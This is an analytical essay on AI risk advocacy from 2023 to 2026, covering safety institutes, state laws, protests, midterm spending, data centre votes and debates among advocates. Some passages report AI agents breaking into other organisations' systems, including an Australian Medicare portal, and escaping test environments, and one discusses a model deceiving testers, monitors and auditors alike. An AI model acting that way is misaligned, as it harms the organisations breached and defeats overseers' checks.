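The British institute that tests AI models has lasted longer. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023, and it recruited technical staff from leading AI companies. Other countries then founded similar bodies, according to Transformer. After Labour won the 2024 election, the new government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute, and it was still testing frontier models in 2026. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This limits what it can do but may have helped it survive, because companies have had little reason to fight it. Ministers of either party can also use its expertise.

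The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is harder to undo than either. According to Transformer, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed its rules on transparency and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with voluntary codes, but failed. The EU later moved to delay and weaken parts of the Act. Even so, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover, The Next Web reported that month. Changing these powers would require agreement between the European Parliament and most member states.

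Inside work therefore produced policies while few people were paying attention, and the policies that survived were harder to cancel or gave opponents less reason to try. It's difficult to say how much the advocates contributed, because officials had just watched a new technology spread to millions of people in a few months, and some would have wanted rules anyway.

### State laws and attempts to override them

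In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Groups concerned about AI risk sponsored it, and actors and some AI company employees campaigned for it publicly. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

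Newsom also asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. The law makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

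The public fight over SB 1047 probably helped SB 53, because Newsom had promised to keep working on the problem and a second veto would have been awkward. But SB 53 was also much easier for companies to accept. Several already published similar safety documents voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom may have been willing to sign a transparency law all along. If so, SB 1047 helped mainly by making SB 53 look moderate, which is a radical flank effect between two bills with the same author.

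In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another law on safety plans and incident reports for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Companies that dislike such laws have asked Congress for preemption, which means that federal law would override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of the same tax bill that repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

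The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed and he was going to lose. AI risk groups had lobbied against the ban, but so had Republican governors, state attorneys general of both parties and child safety groups. State officials were defending their own powers and had easy access to their senators. The ban might well have failed even if AI risk groups had not lobbied against it.

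Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill but didn't find enough support. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot override a state law by itself. Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives, still wanted a single national rulebook in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Opponents of preemption have had the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found among defenders of existing policy.

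### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI's early protests stayed small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who really understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers agreed to stop too. This was a small request, since the promise would have bound the company only if its rivals agreed, but the strike ended without it.

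Activists marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026. On 11 July they marched there again, from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*, Mission Local). Tactics became more disruptive the following month. On 10 August, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Four days later, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop 2026) describes the event as one stop in a national campaign.

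The largest coalition so far organised a walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable, founded in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labour unions, led the walkout with the demand "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. One sign at OpenAI's San Francisco office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a different concern from losing control of AI.

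London had two marches soon afterwards, with different demands. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that protesters on 21 November called for a pause on the most advanced systems and for international regulation. The organisers of the 5 December march made less specific demands. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight and regulation, and lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its reasons. Murden (2026) covered that march for the newspaper Socialist Worker in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*.

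| Date | Protest | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Foot |
| 11 July 2026 | March on three AI companies, San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 10 August 2026 | Occupation of OpenAI's office, Washington | 13 students | Wilkins |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout rally at OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | March to Downing Street, London | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS |
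| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Murden |

These crowds are far too small to matter in an election. Britain has roughly 69 million people, so at the rate estimated in *Do Protests Work?*, a march of 1,000 would move the vote by less than 0.02 percentage points. If the marches influence anyone, they probably do so by attracting attention or encouraging sympathetic politicians.

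Many more people have joined PauseAI UK's campaign than have marched. Tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, according to Foot, who attributes the surge to news about AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said it had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". If at least 20,000 people signed up, the November march drew at most one person for every twenty who did. Signing up takes almost no effort, so on Lohmann's theory politicians learn less from it than from marching. But because PauseAI already existed, it was ready to recruit people when the news broke.

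The best case for the protesters' influence on a government is that of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called for global AI safeguards on 30 November, nine days after the larger march ended at Downing Street. But by 12 September, more than 70 parliamentarians were already pressing him to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). PauseAI protested at his gates three days after that report, following an Anthropic researcher's warning of a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Six days before Burnham spoke, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop.

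IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) describes Burnham's appeal to other world leaders before Britain hosts the G20 summit in 2027. His appeal is close to what the parliamentarians wanted and to half of what the marchers wanted, but it doesn't include a pause. The protests may have made the subject more pressing for Burnham, but the parliamentarians and the attacks gave him enough reason to act even without the protests.

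### AI money in the midterms

Outside pressure can also come through elections, and in 2026 the AI industry spent heavily on them, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit did not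 spend the money on elections.

Totals for this spending differ because the trackers count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole election cycle | Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $21.3 million | The two main networks, for or against Alex Bores | Sledge |
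| About $23 million | The same contest: $15 million for Bores and $8.1 million against him | Stan |

More than 40 per cent of the networks' primary spending therefore went on one candidate, Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly. He ran for a seat in Congress in the June Democratic primary and came second to Micah Lasher.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, and other politicians may have learned that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars of attack advertising. But Lasher, who won, also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Super PACs also spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so his loss is poor evidence that money from either side decided the race.

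The networks then became much more cautious. Shortly before the vote, Sledge analysed federal records and found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. This fits Culpepper's claim that business loses power as an issue becomes more salient.

In November, the AI industry's candidate lost the competitive race on which the industry had spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Stan notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

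He may have been too pessimistic, though. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where its favoured candidates were likely to win anyway. A donor who does this is probably seeking the candidates' gratitude rather than trying to change the result. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get meetings more easily, so the industry could still gain from the election despite its public defeats. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left.

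### Data centres and the Democratic wave

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of these votes. Five towns there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

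The score makes opposition look closer to unanimous than it was, because a 55 to 45 vote counts the same as a 90 to 10 vote. In a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their own community. With opposition at that level, the industry should expect to lose nearly every local vote. Opponents may also have been more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they expected to win, which is the selection problem Kollman identified.

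AI risk advocates can claim little of the credit for the votes against data centres. The main concerns were energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over pollution for years. In Texas, the argument was often about tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's tax exemption for data centres costs it nearly $3.3 billion, and quotes an organiser who said rural voters resented this while their schools were closing.

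The effect of data centres on the races for Congress and governor is less clear. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this as proof that it was a data centre election. But a voter can name several major factors, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue. President Trump, the cost of living and corruption were also among the most discussed campaign subjects.

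The exit polls also suggest that many people's views on data centres didn't decide their vote. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted predominantly for Republicans. If data centres had decided the vote for many of them, more should have switched parties.

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy before the election. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning, 13 were AI "boosters". This alone doesn't show that supporting AI hurt them, since the losers in a Democratic wave will mostly be Republicans. The evidence would be stronger if boosters lost more often than other Republicans in equally close districts. If 87 per cent of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, then boosters lost at the same rate as other Republicans.

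The issue of data centres probably helped Democrats where they could connect it to household costs. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that candidates with tough positions on data centres ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Advertisements against Graham said she cared more about the president's data centre than about her constituents' living expenses. It's hard to separate the two complaints in a message like that.

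More encouragingly for AI risk advocates, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress had similar ratings on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed widely only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). At least in these ratings, AI safety had not yet become a partisan issue the way climate change did.

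### Why did AI companies start asking for a slowdown?

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported a joint slowdown in AI development. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that such statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

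These calls resemble what Trazzi demanded in his hunger strike a year earlier, but they did not commit anyone to act. Anthropic released a record-setting model on 9 November, and OpenAI roughly matched it by the following week, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Access for outside evaluators was a more concrete change. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact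 confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements are voluntary, so each company could presumably end its own.

The companies might have done these things because of public pressure, pressure from staff, or the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

The incidents came first, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age. The incidents help explain what the companies offered, since an evaluator inside the company might notice an agent escaping its test environment but can do nothing about electricity bills. They also brought legal trouble. By October the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies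 in an investigation that began in the summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News.

But the executives called for a slowdown in September, when the public was learning about the incidents, though they could have done so in June or July. This suggests that the incidents alone were not enough and that publicity mattered. The executives may also have needed time to investigate, or to find out whether their rivals would agree.

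Staff are a plausible link between the incidents and the executives' decisions, because they hear about failures before anyone else and are expensive to replace. The Anthropic researcher's extinction warning had appeared by 12 September, shortly before the lawsuit over the slowdown calls. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. This shows how worried staff were, but not that they had demanded either of the evaluator announcements, which both came earlier. Google's employees failed to stop its Pentagon contract the same year, so alarm among staff doesn't always change a company's decisions. It probably has more effect when the leaders already share some of it.

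The evidence that organised protest had an effect is the weakest. Protesters had marched on the companies' offices and occupied one of them before September, but PauseAI's surge in support came after the hacking stories and the warnings. The election can't have caused the slowdown calls or Anthropic's agreement with METR, since both came before it. But candidates had been attacking data centres for months, and executives could see that the public was turning against them. In Baron and colleagues' model, companies regulate themselves to avoid worse treatment later. Public hostility might also explain why executives made their appeals openly instead of quietly asking officials for an exemption.

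Given this order of events, the incidents probably caused most of the change, partly by alarming staff and the public. Protesters helped keep the incidents in the news, as they did in Bellevue, but the companies would probably have faced much the same pressure from regulators, employees and reporters without the protesters.

### What lawmakers might do next

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Investigations are the safest forecast because committees can hold them without the president's agreement. According to Stanciuc, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

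New federal laws are less certain. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed expires on 3 January 2027, including Moran's incident reporting bill and the FRONTIER Act, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A reporting rule with Republican sponsors has a better chance than a freeze. Preemption will probably be harder to pass than before, unless its supporters offer Democrats strong national rules in exchange.

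Tougher rules on data centres are more likely in the states. In Texas, the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock recounts. James Talarico wants to end the state's tax exemption for data centres, but he won a seat in the US Senate, which doesn't vote on state taxes.

In Britain, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. The EU may turn to enforcement next. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Act, which is the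 inside advocates' most durable law, may not apply to the incidents that most increased public demand for AI legislation.

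## Which lessons carry over to AI risk, and what do advocates dispute?

The people who most fear an AI catastrophe disagree about the lessons of these events. Some think private advice produced nearly every policy that has lasted, while others think public anger has given them a chance to win larger changes. Older movements had similar arguments, and their experience can help, but AI differs from those causes in ways that sometimes change which approach is better.

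### Private advice or open briefings

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, does about 70 per cent of its work out of public view, through memos and letters to individual policymakers. One of its co-founders, who started out in public campaigning, said in 2026 that he used to be a "bazooka" in meetings, delivering an urgent message without much thought for what the official needed. Now he tries to be a "useful assistant". He finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and perhaps introduces someone helpful. Weeks or months later, the official may ask him about AI risk, and by then she trusts his answer.

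He thinks the bazooka can work in a parliament, because an advocate who annoys one member still has hundreds left to try. But he argues that AI policy in France depends on a handful of people in the executive who all know each other. By his account, the patient approach helped get questions about whistleblower protection and severe risks into the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which companies report on their own safety practices.

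ControlAI, a campaign group in London, concentrates on legislators instead. Its staff openly explain the risk of extinction to as many legislators as possible, and hope that support from legislators and pressure from the public will together force ministers to act. The group has briefed more than 140 British legislators.

Each group may be right about its own country. A British prime minister depends on Parliament, and more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing Burnham about superintelligence two months before he called for global safeguards. A French president is more independent of parliament, and the EU had already passed the main law on AI. The AIDS case also supports finding the right official, since Fauci could start parallel track without a vote. But access to an executive can end with an election, as CeSIA's co-founder acknowledges. A new government can also quickly undo a friendly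 one's work, as happened with Biden's executive order.

A critic who works in French AI policy raised a separate objection, which is that nobody corrects private work. Somebody will probably point out a bad argument that a campaigner publishes, but other experts may never see a bad memo that an adviser gives a minister, and the minister may stop listening to all of them. An adviser who wants to be invited back also has a reason to avoid bringing unwelcome news. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI adds that when officials adopt an adviser's wording, it may only show that the adviser chose wording they already found acceptable. Advisers could publish their memos after a decision is made, though officials might then confide in them less.

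Insiders and outsiders also tend to disagree about the technology. Insiders mostly want to add more safeguards, each of them imperfect. Suppose tests, monitoring and outside audits would each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a model that can deceive the testers may be able to deceive the monitors and auditors too, and then all three could miss it close to 20 per cent of the time.

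Campaigners who expect safeguards to fail together see little value in adding a third and would rather ask for a halt. CeSIA's co-founder replies that another safeguard might catch a model misbehaving, and that such evidence would make stronger measures politically possible. News of escaped AI agents in 2026 gives his argument some support, since it seems to have helped PauseAI's recruitment more than three years of protest did.

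### A movement that can change its mind

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He thinks politicians would do much more if voters did, because they fear being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about. This is the main argument for a mass movement. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued since 2023 that public campaigning is a neglected complement to the field's inside work. Social Change Lab describes AI advocacy as "insider-focused", which points to the same gap.

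The policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against such a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (autumn 2025). He argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, whereas useful AI policies keep changing. If people had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, their demand would be unworkable by now. Experts can drop an outdated proposal after a few meetings, but a movement's supporters may see that as betrayal.

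He also thinks that members couldn't tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A road safety movement can count deaths, so it can switch from seat belts to speed limits without losing its purpose. Some apparent victories might even make things worse. For example, a company might stop releasing its strongest models but keep using them internally, where outsiders can't examine them.

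Leicht also worries that organisers would spoil the support they already have. Politicians don't much care about 5,000 activists' votes, but they may take 5,000 phone calls as a sign of what many other voters think. If they learn that a donor paid to organise the callers, they will discount the calls, just as the leader in Lohmann's model discounts a protest with too many predictable marchers. Leicht prefers small groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children.

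His argument about outdated demands applies most strongly to technical ones. The nuclear freeze campaign kept the same slogan for years while weapons changed, and a call for an international halt to superintelligence doesn't depend on any particular model or amount of computing power. But the campaign had no legislation ready when Congress became interested. A movement can keep a simple goal if specialists revise the policies that would achieve it and members trust them to do so. ACT UP's split over access to officials shows how hard it can be to maintain that trust.

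Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, has tried to design a movement that stays on message. In *Memo* (Grace, 2026), she proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a short statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. They would "make noise" about it, for example by talking to their families at Thanksgiving or ringing bells outside AI companies that took a dangerous step. She hopes that a simple statement will make drift less likely and easier to police. A warning also doesn't go out of date the way a threshold does. But politicians could respond to a general alarm with almost any AI law, including a useless one, which is another of Leicht's concerns.

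Advocates also don't know how much they need to explain. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, launched an advertising campaign that it planned to take to cinemas. The LessWrong user rcc (2026) complains in *rcc's Shortform* that the advert neither defines superintelligence nor says why it would kill anyone. Viewers already agree that extinction is bad, so they may learn nothing new. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies. If so, the advert might raise salience, which Wiblin thinks is missing, without changing anyone's beliefs.

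The political theorist Hélène Landemore doubts that slogans will slow AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the world's population and be independent of companies and governments. The residents' review board on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an encouraging precedent, but the city council could turn that board's recommendations into law. A global assembly would instead have to persuade governments to act, so it would need a movement or well-placed allies.

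Events since 2025 have partly tested Leicht's predictions. The "Freeze AI Now" walkout did attract people with other priorities, including data centres' water use. But the movement has not obviously made concern about AI less credible to politicians, and its reach is broader than he feared. A bestselling book about extinction by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares won praise from both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and a congressman held it up in the House in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary. The movement may still become a liability, for instance if one party adopts it.

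### Jobs, children and data centres

Few people will join a movement that talks only about extinction. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy, who organises the left-wing part of a coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, therefore thinks AI risk advocates need allies who care about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. He argues that the industry will always have more money and political influence than AI risk advocates, and that Congress will write AI laws to suit whichever organised groups turn up.

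McCoy calls the public's complaints "symptoms" of one problem, which is that a small group of executives and investors is gaining enormous power without any guardrails. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that explains AI risk to the public, similarly wants to "take side roads", starting with concerns people already have. A parent who first worries about her son's chatbot, or about the data centre behind his school, may later worry about companies losing control of their models.

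Leicht replied that a broad movement would eventually drop the risk that matters most. A moratorium on data centres can attract many supporters and still be poor safety policy. If a town bans a data centre, the company may build it fifty miles away and train the same model there. The company may also offer cheaper electricity or more local jobs, which could satisfy most of the coalition.

The climate movement's experience partly supports both men. In the BlueGreen Alliance, unions and environmentalists each wanted something that could go into the same bill, and the unions' part made the subsidies more popular without making them less green. A coalition for AI safety might not find a similar deal, because demands that could attract allies, such as lower electricity bills, don't make a model easier to control.

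An incident reporting rule is more promising. Parents could learn when chatbots had harmed children, unions could learn about failures at work, and AI risk advocates could learn about AI systems' attempts to escape human control. An alliance to stop something can need even less agreement. The groups that lobbied against preemption in 2025 wanted states to keep the power to pass AI laws, though they would have used that power for different things.

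McCoy's strategy could also make AI safety a partisan issue. Before the midterms, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar ratings on AI safety but were far apart on data centres. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, an early attempt at a local alliance, includes the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. It may do well in Pittsburgh, but in a state where Republicans control the legislature, an alliance with veterans or churches might achieve more. An advocate who had already joined a campaign against data centres could find such an alliance harder to set up.

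### Should the more careful companies stop?

AI risk advocates disagree most bitterly about companies such as Anthropic, which keep building AI while warning that it could destroy humanity. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his account, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think that a company worried about AI must stop building it even if rivals continue, and that the company's worried employees should quit even if they work on safety.

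Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen. His fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment (making AI act as people intend) would stay ahead, pause together shortly before AI became uncontrollable, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up. On this view, persuading the careful companies to quit now would mostly give the lead to careless ones. He argued earlier that shaming campaigns do the most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame.

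Whether a campaign against the careful companies helps depends heavily on how likely Plan C is to work. Suppose that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe with a global pause and a 60 per cent chance under Plan C, without one, and that a pause is 10 per cent likely. The overall chance is then 63 per cent. If the campaign makes a pause 15 per cent likely but lowers the chance under Plan C to 57 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 62 per cent. If Plan C instead had a 20 per cent chance, and the campaign lowered it to 17, the overall chance would rise from 27 to about 28 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, so two people can agree about the campaign's effects and still disagree about whether to join it.

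Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that Plan C therefore matters. But he expects a reasonable amount of pressure to help with both, because it makes companies and governments take the danger more seriously. He also considers it obvious that people who quit AI companies and explain why raise awareness.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects that Alexander chose an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Activists such as Trazzi have asked for a seemingly smaller commitment, a promise to stop if everyone else does. Irving doubts that this is easier for a company, because it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped.

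| Position | What a careful company should do now | If its rivals continue |
|---|---|---|
| SURA, as Alexander defines it | Stop, and warn the public | Stay stopped |
| Irving's conditional pause | Stop capabilities research and reassign staff | Start again |
| Alexander's Plan C | Keep its lead over less careful companies | Use the lead for safety work, then release the AI just ahead of them |

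Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that everyone in a race can believe they are the good side. A Chinese company, or an American one that talks only about beating China, could use the same reasoning to speed up. He thinks people should behave in ways that would still be good if everyone did, and that Plan C fails this test.

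Alexander answered with an analogy to war. He opposes war, but once negotiations had failed he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) instead compares a careful AI company to citizens who raise a militia to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. The government would want to stop both the citizens and the cartels. Pace's analogy seems closer, because an AI company creates some of the danger to everyone, whereas Ukraine is defending itself. But it assumes a government that can arrest both sides, and Alexander's argument depends on there being no such government.

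Project Maven supports part of Alexander's argument, since the Pentagon found other contractors when Google left. Supermarkets had reason to copy the first chain that dropped GM ingredients, but a company that stopped developing frontier models could lose customers to its competitors. Irving's version would reduce this loss by keeping the product staff at work, but probably only for a few months, since customers would eventually want a competitor's better model.

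Employees who agree with the critics still have to decide whether to leave. According to Craig Scott's *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. Departures can reduce the share of employees who are worried about AI risk. If 30 people in a team of 100 are worried about catastrophe and 20 of them leave, only 10 of the remaining 80 are worried. But the Google researchers who stayed to fight the 2026 Pentagon deal achieved little, so staying doesn't guarantee influence. An employee can try to gauge her influence by asking for one specific change and seeing what happens.

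Advocates can put pressure on a company without asking it to close. In 2024, someone writing on Anthropic's behalf in a discussion on *Habryka's Shortform Feed* asked outsiders to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers". In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin accuses the company of lobbying against regulation and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, though it later endorsed the milder SB 53. Campaigners could publicise how each company lobbies on each bill, criticise companies that oppose safeguards and credit those that support them. Less of the pressure would then fall on the companies that are most easily shamed, and even advocates who accept Plan C have reason to want that.

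### Threats and violence

A few people have gone much further than Alexander's critics, who are arguing about resignations and pauses. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November 2025 after an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies. Stop AI distanced itself from him and said it was committed to nonviolence.

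On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction, and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two other people for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. Transformer reports that they had no known connection to the first suspect.

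PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Most people in AI safety also condemned the attack. Many people outside the field did not, and some joked about it online or asked how to pay the suspects' bail. That reaction resembled the praise for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. It seems to have had more to do with anger at rich executives than with superintelligence, so AI safety groups can't do much about it by toning down their warnings.

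Leicht had warned months before the attack that moderates would suffer for what radicals did. He accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart, and he thinks AI safety is too unfamiliar for people to do so. Its policy groups and protest groups also share some funders, which gives opponents a link to point to. The suspect's presence on PauseAI's server made such links easy to draw, though anyone could join the server.

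Moderate groups have tried to keep a visible distance. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. A quick dismissal probably protects a group's access to officials, but the group can also lose an effective speaker.

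There is little sign so far that the attack shut moderates out. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators greater access six months later, and Burnham took up the cause of AI safeguards in November. These decisions had other causes and might have come sooner without the violence. The experiments on radical flanks found a small rise in moderates' popularity, but they didn't involve AI groups, and a gain like that could not justify attacking anyone. An attack in this field could also lead companies to close themselves off from outside experts.

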